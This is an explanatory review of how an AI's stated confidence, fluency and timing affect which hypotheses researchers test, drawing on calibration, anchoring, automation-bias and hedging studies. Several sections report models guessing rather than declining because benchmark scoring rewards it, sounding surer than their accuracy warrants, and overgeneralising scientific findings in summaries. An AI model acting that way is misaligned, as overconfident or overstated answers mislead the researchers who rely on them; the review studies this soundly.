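# How confident AI answers change what researchers decide to investigate next

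## How could a confident answer change what a researcher studies next?

Researchers now put scientific questions to large language models (LLMs). *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes how an LLM can suggest a mechanism, find literature on it, plan an experiment and write the analysis code, all within one conversation. Much of the research on such answers examines whether they are right. But a confident answer could also affect what a researcher does next, by leading her to consider fewer explanations or skip a check she would otherwise have made. Few experiments vary an AI's confidence and then record which study a scientist chooses next, so most of the evidence comes from related settings, such as medical diagnosis, and from publication records.

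Suppose a cell biologist finds that a compound stops tumour cells from dividing, and an LLM's explanation is that it blocks a certain enzyme. She has several options but can't pursue them all. She can follow up the enzyme hypothesis by looking for stronger compounds of the same kind, or test a rival hypothesis, such as that the compound damages DNA. She can replicate the original experiment to check whether the cells really stop dividing. Or she can treat the matter as settled and work on something else.

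In *Economy of Research*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated this kind of choice as a problem of dividing limited energy, time and money among investigations. Each further gain in precision is worth less than the one before and takes more resources to achieve. Beyond some point an investigation is no longer worthwhile, so leaving a question alone can be good scientific practice. Peirce's rule was to begin with the study that offers the greatest return, continue until its return falls to that of the next best, and then carry both forward.

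Peirce also thought that researchers give too much weight to how likely a hypothesis seems. In FromThePage's transcript of *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he advised trying a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one seems much less likely. Fischer's *Pursuitworthy Experiments* starts from a related distinction that the philosopher Larry Laudan later drew between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it. An LLM's "95% likely" is mainly relevant to whether to accept a hypothesis. The biologist may still have good reason to spend a week on an idea that she thinks has a one-in-ten chance of being right.

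### The basic terms

*Stated confidence* is how sure an answer sounds, in numbers or in wording. The LLM might give a 95% chance that the compound blocks the enzyme, or write that it "clearly" does.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If the biologist checks a hundred answers for which the model stated 95% confidence and finds 75 correct, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points on that kind of question. She could not have learned this from one answer.

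*Fluency* is how smoothly an answer reads, regardless of its accuracy. A polished paragraph about the enzyme and a clumsy one can make the same claim with the same 95% confidence. Psychologists usually define fluency as how easily a reader processes the text. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. Readers judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged the yellow ones true at about the rate expected by chance.

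*Anchoring* is the influence of a first value or answer on later judgements. Once the biologist has read that the enzyme is the target, she may keep using that idea to explain stray results, even after she learns that the model had no data on her compound.

*Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem the machine didn't flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. The biologist makes a commission error if she orders enzyme inhibitors despite contrary evidence from her own measurements, and an omission error if she never looks for DNA damage because the LLM didn't mention it. The omission error is harder to notice because it produces no bad result.

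*Hypothesis exploration* is the number of different explanations a researcher or field considers and tests, so counting experiments is a poor way to measure it. Five experiments on the enzyme test one explanation, while one experiment each on the enzyme, DNA damage and a contaminated growth medium test three.

### When skipping a test is rational

Suppose a decisive test of the enzyme hypothesis costs $10,000, and acting on the hypothesis when it is wrong costs $100,000 because the laboratory spends a year on useless inhibitors. If the hypothesis is right with probability p, the expected loss from skipping the test is $100,000 × (1 − p).

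The LLM gives its answer with 95% confidence. If that figure is accurate, the expected loss from skipping the test is 100 × 0.05 = 5, half the price of the test, so skipping it looks right. But suppose answers like this one, all given with 95% confidence, are correct only 75% of the time. The expected loss is then 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the biologist should run the test.

Testing and skipping the test have the same expected loss when p is 90%. If the model is calibrated, a biologist who skips the test at 95% is making a sound decision. In a hundred such cases she loses about 500 on wrong hypotheses, whereas testing every one would have used 1,000. If only 75% of those answers are right, she saves the same 1,000 but loses about 2,500. So a drop in testing after AI answers is not enough to show harm without data on how often the answers were right and how much was lost to the mistakes.

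Overconfidence does harm here only if it pushes the model's stated confidence above 90%, the point at which the biologist skips the test. A model that gives 85% and is right 75% of the time is badly calibrated, but she would run the test at either figure. Underconfidence can also do harm. If the model gives 80% and is right 95% of the time, she spends 10 on the test to avoid an expected loss of 5.

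The break-even probability depends on the costs of testing and of being wrong. If AI-written code and cheaper assays reduce the cost of the test to 2, the break-even probability rises to 98%, and even a calibrated 95% no longer justifies skipping the test. If later projects build on the enzyme claim, so that an error costs 1,000, a test at the old price of 10 is worth running at any probability below 99%. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for checks that haven't been done on a claim already in use, and they advise stopping to check whenever several conclusions rest on one unexamined assumption.

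Similar reasoning applies to replication. In *Deciding What to Replicate*, Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021) define a claim's replication value by how much it matters to be certain about the claim and how uncertain it remains on current evidence. Their example of a poor candidate is the Stroop effect, the delay people show when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Psychology classes already replicate it hundreds of times a year, so researchers would learn almost nothing from twenty more replications. An assured AI answer can make a researcher feel less uncertain about a claim without adding any evidence. She then ranks the claim lower, even though it needs replication as much as before. The ranking matters because competition for funding is stiff. When the Dutch science funder NWO set aside 3 million euros for replication in 2016, it could support only about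 a tenth of the proposals each year.

Researchers also decline to replicate for reasons unrelated to confidence. In *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) describe an attitude they call the Book of Conversations. Scientists with this attitude read the literature as an exchange of ideas and see no general duty to replicate its findings. A low rate of replication among AI users could reflect that attitude.

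### Four influences in one answer

Suppose the LLM names the enzyme with 95% confidence before the biologist has written down any ideas of her own, and includes ready-made code for an enzyme assay. If she then studies the enzyme, at least four things could explain her choice: the suggestion itself, the stated confidence, the timing, and the code. Many studies of AI advice do not separate them.

The content of the answer may have persuaded her, and a colleague who hesitantly suggested the same enzyme might have had the same effect. Content alone can matter a great deal. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved without help. The study compared correct advice with incorrect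 advice, so it doesn't show what a more hesitant tone would have done.

The stated confidence may have persuaded her, perhaps along with the fluent prose. To find out, an experimenter has to keep the enzyme claim the same and change only the number or the wording, as experiments on tone do.

It may matter whether the answer came before she had thought of DNA damage. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, contrasts clinicians who form hypotheses first and then treat the AI's output as further evidence with clinicians who start from the output. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale, not as observed groups, so the effect of timing still needs to be tested.

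Finally, the code may let her run the enzyme assay in a day, while a DNA damage assay still takes a month. Following Peirce's advice, she would then test the enzyme first even if she didn't trust the 95%, and an observer could easily mistake her choice to save time for anchoring. Easier methods changed what researchers studied well before LLMs, without any confident answer from a machine. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, point out that when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires, which are easy to run online, became more common than measures of behaviour.

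A smoothly written research plan could seem to require less work than it does. In an experiment summarised in *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, Song and Schwarz gave people exercise instructions in a clear or an unclear font. Those who read the unclear font expected the exercise to take longer and were less willing to do it. The experiment did not test how people choose research projects. The difficulty of checking an answer also matters, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

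### Illusions of understanding

Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, fear that widespread use of AI tools will lead science to "produce more but understand less". They begin with the observation that people rely on what others know and often mistake that knowledge for their own. In one study, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported that they understood it better themselves, though they had no basis for saying so. People make a similar mistake after looking up explanations on the internet. Messeri and Crockett expect people to trust AI tools in the same way, because the tools seem objective and appear to overcome human limits. They describe three illusions that could result.

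- The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. The biologist reads a clear account of the enzyme and takes it for a grasp of the mechanism.
- The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is the belief that one is searching all the testable hypotheses, when the search covers only those that AI tools can test.
- The *illusion of objectivity* is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, when it carries those of its developers and training data.

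The breadth illusion goes with what they call a monoculture of knowing. A science that favours the questions AI handles well runs a risk like that of a farmer who plants a single crop, which is efficient but could all be lost to one pest. Crockett concluded in an interview for Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* that funders may one day have to reserve money for research that AI tools cannot do.

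Of the three illusions, the illusion of exploratory breadth most directly affects the choice of a next study. Better calibration would not fix it, because a probability like the 95% in the example is assigned only to a hypothesis someone has already proposed, so explanations nobody has listed are left out.

AI agents can run into this difficulty too. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes trials in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol chose their own measurements while trying to discover an equation. The data had a narrow peak in a region that nobody had yet measured. A standard strategy is to measure where the leading candidate models disagree most, but this works only if the candidates already differ where the new phenomenon lies. The agents succeeded when they measured in the unmeasured region early and followed up the anomaly they found there.

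Messeri and Crockett's paper is an argument about where science may go. In the experiments behind it, people explained things, searched the web and answered test questions. None of the experiments recorded scientists choosing what to investigate. Messeri and Crockett also limit their claim to some uses of AI.

### The case that AI widens the search

Human intuition also leaves most hypotheses unexamined. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) notes that in fields such as cosmology and genetics, researchers have had remarkable success with promising subsets of the possible models but have never looked at the rest.

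The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model this formally. A team that knows A existing ideas can combine them in 2^A − 1 ways, or 1,048,575 ways for 20 ideas. The team can examine only a small fraction of these combinations. In the limiting case the economists adopt, it can examine A × ln 2 of them, or about 14 for 20 ideas. Choosing which 14 takes judgement. The economists see AI as a set of prediction tools that help with such choices, and they expect people to remain necessary where data are sparse.

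Their model divides research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. Overall productivity is the product of the stages' productivities, so one very weak stage keeps it low. The clearest gains so far are in design. If each molecule an AI model proposes has probability γ of working, a team needs on average 1/γ tests to find a good one, and raising γ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 cuts the expected number from 1,000 to 50. The team could use what it saves to test a rival hypothesis.

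AI can also supply new questions. Ludwig and Mullainathan, whose work Agrawal and colleagues discuss, started from the finding that a defendant's appearance predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial. Their algorithm altered mug shots step by step to make release more likely, and people then described two changes, in how well-groomed the face was and how full it was. Grooming is easy to guess, but Agrawal and colleagues think an unaided researcher would probably not have found the fullness of the face.

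Using AI can also create more checking work. The same chapter cites a study by Cavalli, who found that after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to validate and interpret the predictions.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a better γ improves the search within a space already chosen. This helps the biologist if she wants a molecule that binds to her enzyme, but if the cells stopped dividing because of DNA damage, she will only search the wrong space faster. A longer list of hypotheses helps only if she can choose among them, and Celik and Al-Hashimi warn of a flood of alternatives that gives researchers no basis for choosing. Agrawal and colleagues call the early evidence mixed on whether AI use has narrowed the range of research topics.

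In a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, accurate AI can reduce shared knowledge. People with good recommendations put less effort into learning for themselves, and that effort had been adding to what everyone knows. If the AI is accurate enough and effort responds strongly enough, the shared stock of general knowledge disappears. The test-or-skip example has a small version of this problem. A biologist who rightly skips the test at a calibrated 95% saves her laboratory 5 on average, but other laboratories never get the result the test would have produced.

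## Do people believe an AI answer because it sounds sure?

A biologist who skips a test because an LLM gave its answer with 95% confidence is relying on the model to be confident only when its answer is well supported. Current models differ widely in how well they do this. Experiments also suggest that readers are poor at telling, from the answer alone, when a model is overconfident.

### How often current models guess

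AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models. The firm says an AI agent wrote the first version's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They cover six areas, including health, law, software engineering and science. A model may decline to answer.

The firm measures guessing with what it calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

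incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 25%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, although only 10% of its responses were wrong. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the right answer, but doesn't measure how often it lacks the right answer.

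By this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often. Its rate at maximum effort was 59% in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, had a rate of 50% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Two Google models did much better at high effort, with rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

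A researcher reading an answer wants to know something slightly different, namely how likely it is to be right given that the model chose to answer. The published scores allow a rough estimate. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Combined with the hallucination rates, these scores imply the following:

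| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Right, among answers that were fully right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | about 93% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly, but when Gemini 4 Carbon gives an answer, it is more likely to be right. The biologist in the earlier example should skip her test only if the answer has at least a 90% chance of being right. If her questions were like those in AA-Omniscience, an answer from Gemini 4 Carbon would just exceed that threshold and one from Claude Opus 5.5 would fall short. Her questions are probably harder, though, because AA-Omniscience covers established facts and her hypothesis is untested.

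These figures change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% is not directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. When the test began in November 2025, even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

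Hallucination rates depend heavily on the measure, so a rate means little unless readers know what the developer counted. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, and Fortune (2026) found that the company had cut the figure to 2% by later that afternoon.

### Why models guess

One explanation for why AI answers sound sure is that developers have rewarded models for it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a model to a student in an exam that gives a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student should never leave a blank. Most of the widely used AI benchmarks they examined scored models this way.

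Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines whenever it doesn't know, it gets 60 right and none wrong. If it always guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average. Guessing therefore ranks higher when only right answers count. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores 28 and declining scores 60.

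Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state how sure a model has to be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 90%. The biologist has the same break-even point when she decides whether to skip her test.

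The scoring explains why guessing persists, but Kalai and colleagues trace its origin to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage. Specialised research has many facts of this kind, such as the result of one assay in one paper.

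*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting two reasons why models sound sure even when they are guessing. First, much of their training text comes from online question-and-answer forums, where people often express certainty in their questions and hedge in their answers. Second, developers later adjust models to the preferences of human raters, who tend to prefer assured answers.

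Models have some usable information about their own uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to decline. The probability a model assigned to its first-round answer strongly predicted whether it declined in the second round, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations they tested. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, they also found that boosting the internal activity associated with confidence made the model decline less often, while suppressing it made the model decline more often.

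In the same study, each model rated its confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's underlying probabilities did, so readers who see only the words miss some of the available information about the model's uncertainty. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones might express their uncertainty better in words.

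### Summaries that claim more than the study

An answer can also overstate a finding without using confident words. Suppose a paper reports that a compound stopped cell division in two tumour cell lines, and an LLM summarises this as "the compound stops tumour cells from dividing". The summary leaves out the two cell lines and presents a past result as a general fact.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original scientific texts to see whether the summaries made broader claims. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, LLM summaries were nearly five times as likely as summaries by human experts to contain broad generalisations. Most of the models still made broader claims than the original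 texts when they were asked to be accurate.

The newer models in the study tended to write worse summaries than the older ones, despite being more capable in general. But all ten models are now well over a year old, so their error rates can't be assumed to match those of current systems.

This kind of error may matter more than a wrong birthday when researchers choose their next study. A researcher might want to investigate whether the compound works in other tumours, but the summary makes it look as if someone has already answered that question. A warning label for low-confidence answers wouldn't help, since the model's confidence in its summary may be high. Peters and Chin-Yee studied only texts, so how many researchers such summaries mislead is unknown.

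### What happens when the wording changes

Rathi and colleagues separated an answer's tone from its content by leaving out the content. They gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and showed them only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose between relying on the AI and looking up the answer themselves. The study had 45 participants for each of three languages (French, German and Japanese), and each person saw 30 questions in that language and 30 in English.

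When the opening words expressed strong certainty, participants relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied on it less when it hedged. They never saw an answer, so only the wording could have caused this difference.

Rathi and colleagues also measured how often such certainty was misplaced. They had three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and add a phrase expressing how sure they were. When GPT-4o used a strong phrase, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% in Japanese and 18% in Mandarin. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, was wrong in 38% of its strongly worded English answers, and its answers with strong phrases were no more accurate than those with weak ones.

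The researchers multiplied the two rates to estimate how often a reader would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%, in English and about 12% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. This had to be true in the experiment because nobody saw the answers, but a reader who knows some geography would reject a few of the wrong ones.

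Readers adjust to hedging, as the results for Japanese show. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, which matches Japanese usage, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Readers learn little from a phrase that appears in most answers, so they would probably soon ignore the hedges of a model that hedged everything.

Participants relied even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", than on statements that expressed certainty. This matters because models' answers rarely include a level of confidence unless someone asks for it. The biologist is more likely to read "the compound blocks the enzyme" than "I am certain that it does", and the plain version may well persuade her more.

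In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a question with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanation. The researchers then varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

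That finding matters for researchers, who typically get several paragraphs when they ask an AI for a hypothesis. It also means that experimenters who add a hedge to an answer need to keep its length about the same, or they can't separate the effect of the hedge from the effect of the length.

Hedging does not always reduce trust. Rathi and colleagues cite work by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. A reader may take a modest hedge as a sign that the model has considered the question carefully.

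### Does hedging help people find the errors?

A hedge is useful only if it reduces people's acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones. If it reduces both equally, it has just lowered their trust.

In an early test of hedged AI answers, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's replies used the phrase in the title, participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often, and gave more accurate answers themselves. An exploratory analysis linked the gain in accuracy to fewer people following wrong answers, although some still did. An impersonal hedge, "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

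*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises that study differently, as finding that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. This summary fits the results for the impersonal hedge but not the first-person one. The paper's own experiment goes further, because it varied which answers were hedged.

The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a human helper could see a target pattern and told an AI worker which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The helper could not see the worker's board and had to judge from the AI's messages whether it had picked the right piece. The researchers showed these recordings to 210 adults in the UK, who took the helper's point of view. For each move, participants estimated how likely the move was to be right, rated how confident the AI sounded and chose whether to accept the move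 or step in.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves:

| Version | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 59 | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the model itself was unsure | 57 | 60% | 50% |
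| Original message, with the board visible | 83 | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones and accepted nearly four-fifths of each. On average, they thought a move was 78% likely to be right, but the AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

A precise description from the AI cut the acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 percentage points, even though the AI sounded just as confident as before, because people could compare the description with the instruction. If the helper had asked for a pink spiral and the AI described a blue one, the mistake was obvious. Seeing the board helped in the same way. Similarly, if an answer names the cell line and the assay behind a claim, a researcher might be able to compare them with her own experiment.

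Hedging the wrong moves reduced their acceptance further, to 36%, and had little effect on acceptance of the right ones. But the researchers could do this only because they already knew which moves were wrong, information that no AI system in use has.

The fourth version, which is closer to what a real system could do, added the hedge whenever the model's probabilities for the right piece were widely spread. The AI sounded just as unsure as in the third version, but people still accepted half of the wrong moves and now accepted only 60% of the right ones. They accepted 49% of right moves with a hedge, compared with 87% of the same moves without one. So the same words helped when attached to answers people should doubt, but otherwise mostly lowered trust.

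The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. Of the 42 moves it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, flagging moves at random would have done nearly as well.

People may also read the absence of a hedge as reassurance. In the fourth version, they accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves when nothing was hedged. But the difference is small, and acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell in the third version, so the evidence is inconclusive.

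### Why the studies disagree

Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of an explanation was matched to the model's internal confidence. Their result was better than that of Poelitz and colleagues, probably because their models' confidence was a better guide to correctness. They used general-knowledge questions, including multiple-choice ones, and earlier work had found that a model's probabilities can be well calibrated in the multiple-choice format. In the puzzle moves that Poelitz and colleagues showed to participants, the model's stated beliefs were no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones.

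Good calibration alone would not have fixed this. A model that is right 53% of the time and reports 53% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never varies, so it can't help anyone find the errors. Across the full set of puzzle moves, Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's raw probabilities averaged 97%, though only 53% of its placements were right. Asking the model separately for its beliefs lowered the average to 55%. That made it far better calibrated, but the new figures were hardly any better at showing which placements were wrong.

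The model was especially poor at accounting for similar alternatives. Its uncertainty rose, as it should, when the instructions were vague. But when the researchers filled the board with pieces resembling the right one, its uncertainty barely changed, even though its error rate rose from 19% to 50%. It often switched to a similar piece and was nearly as confident in it as it had been in the right one. If the same thing happens with scientific explanations, a model's confidence will be least informative where several mechanisms fit the data about equally well, which is also where a researcher has most to gain from testing more than one. Whether the result carries over is a guess, since picking puzzle pieces is very different from explaining a drug's effects.

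The AI's error rate matters too. In the puzzle study, a participant who rejected every move would have been right 64% of the time, so almost anything that lowered trust would look like an improvement. If a good decision means accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one, the acceptance rates in the table imply that people made good decisions about 43% of the time with the original messages and 54% with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty.

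Suppose the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong moves at the same rates as before. The original messages would have led to good decisions 73% of the time, and the model's own hedges only 59%. Even the hedges targeted by the researchers would have done no better than the original messages. These figures are not predictions, because people would probably adjust to a more accurate AI. But they show that a hedge can raise accuracy in an experiment with a poor AI and lower it in work with a good one. Studies need to count acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, because overall accuracy alone can't distinguish better judgement from lower trust.

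Doubting a correct answer also has worse consequences in some tasks than in others. A helper who questions a correct move loses a few seconds, but a biologist may end up paying for an expensive test she didn't need.

Finally, a warning is only useful if the reader can act on it. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which people saw a confidence score with each AI recommendation. They sensibly accepted high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions didn't improve, because the cases in which the AI had low confidence were also hard for people. The same problem arises in much of research. An LLM may be unsure about a compound's target because the relevant experiments haven't been done. A biologist who has read the same literature can't judge any better, but unlike the participants in that study, she can run the experiments.

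### Tone against track record

People can also judge a system by how often it has been right. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed people several indicators of a machine-learning model's performance at once. The model's stated confidence affected whether people believed its predictions were correct, but the accuracy they had observed themselves had a larger effect on whether they followed its advice.

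The experiments on tone provide limited evidence because participants in the studies by Rathi and by Poelitz and their colleagues judged unfamiliar systems and had little besides wording to go on. A scientist who has used the same LLM for a year has seen it fail and may pay less attention to how it sounds.

Most of the participants were members of the public answering questions outside their own field. Rathi and colleagues chose hard trivia so that people would have to rely on the AI. Someone who knows the subject can judge an answer's content directly, but researchers often use LLMs for neighbouring fields they know less well. Neither study measured whether participants became surer of their own judgement, and participants in both decided only whether to accept an answer or check it, not what to study next.

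Researchers may find it hard to learn how often an AI is right when it sounds sure, because its answers can take so long to check. A trivia player can check each answer within seconds and judge the AI's reliability after a few dozen. A biologist might need a year to find out that an enzyme was the wrong target, and if she trusts the answer enough to skip the test and move on to other work, she may never find out.

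## Do experts stay close to the first answer a machine gives?

The biologist may doubt the model's 95% and still stay close to its answer. Psychologists have studied this effect, called anchoring, for fifty years, mostly by asking people to estimate numbers. Experiments with radiologists and other physicians are closer to her situation because they show what experts do when a machine gives an answer in their own field.

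### How psychologists measure anchoring

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen a 10 and 45 among people who had seen a 65, according to the summary in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*

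The anchoring index expresses this difference as a share of the distance between the anchors:

(median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from a separate group that had seen no anchor.

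A first number can sway experts even in their own field. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents inspect a house and value it. All the agents received the same information except for the asking price. Their valuations differed by about 41% of the difference in asking price, compared with about 48% for students.

It can be reasonable to follow an asking price part of the way, since sellers usually know something about their own house. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested numbers that carried no information about the case. German legal professionals rolled loaded dice that came up as either 3 or 9, then chose a sentence for a shoplifter. The average sentence was about five months after a 3 and about eight months after a 9, and experience did not reduce the effect. Using these averages in place of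 medians, the index is 0.5.

Larger studies have confirmed anchoring. The Many Labs 1 project, described in *Ok Google*, replicated an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the number of babies born in the United States each day, after seeing an anchor of 100 or 50,000. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.88). The effect remained large after the researchers corrected for publication bias.

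The size of the effect varies a great deal, however. It was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or measured something different from the estimate. An earlier version of the analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also found less anchoring among people who knew more about the subject, both in the published studies and in a new preregistered study of 1,968 people. A biologist should therefore be less prone to anchoring when she asks an LLM about her own speciality than when she asks about a neighbouring field. She would have trouble finding out how prone she is, because most tasks for measuring individual susceptibility are very unreliable (Röseler, 2024).

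### Why a first answer might crowd out others

There are two main explanations of anchoring. The first, insufficient adjustment, is that people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. The second, selective accessibility, is that people consider whether the anchor could be right and recall evidence that fits it. That evidence is still in their minds when they make their own estimate.

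Only selective recall predicts that a researcher will think of fewer rival hypotheses. Adjustment needs a scale, so the biologist can lower the model's 95% to 85%, but "blocks an enzyme" and "damages DNA" aren't points on a scale. Insufficient adjustment would therefore leave her too sure of the enzyme without affecting how many other explanations she lists. Under selective recall, asking herself whether the enzyme is the target will remind her of papers on enzyme inhibitors, and she may not think of the odd result that suggested DNA damage.

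Neither explanation has done well in recent tests. If people stop adjusting too soon, giving them less time should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no such effect in four studies with 898 people (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025). Selective recall has some support from Englich and colleagues, who found that incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one. But Harris and colleagues (2019) repeatedly failed to replicate a key result behind the theory. The evidence that anchors shift people's numerical estimates is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they keep people from thinking of other ideas.

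### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the average share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly, with standard deviations in brackets.

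| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% (11.7) | 19.8% (14.0) |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% (10.1) | 24.8% (11.6) |
| Very experienced | 82.3% (4.2) | 45.5% (9.1) |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still on fewer than half of the images. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

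The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how readers reacted to what they believed was an AI rather than to a working product.

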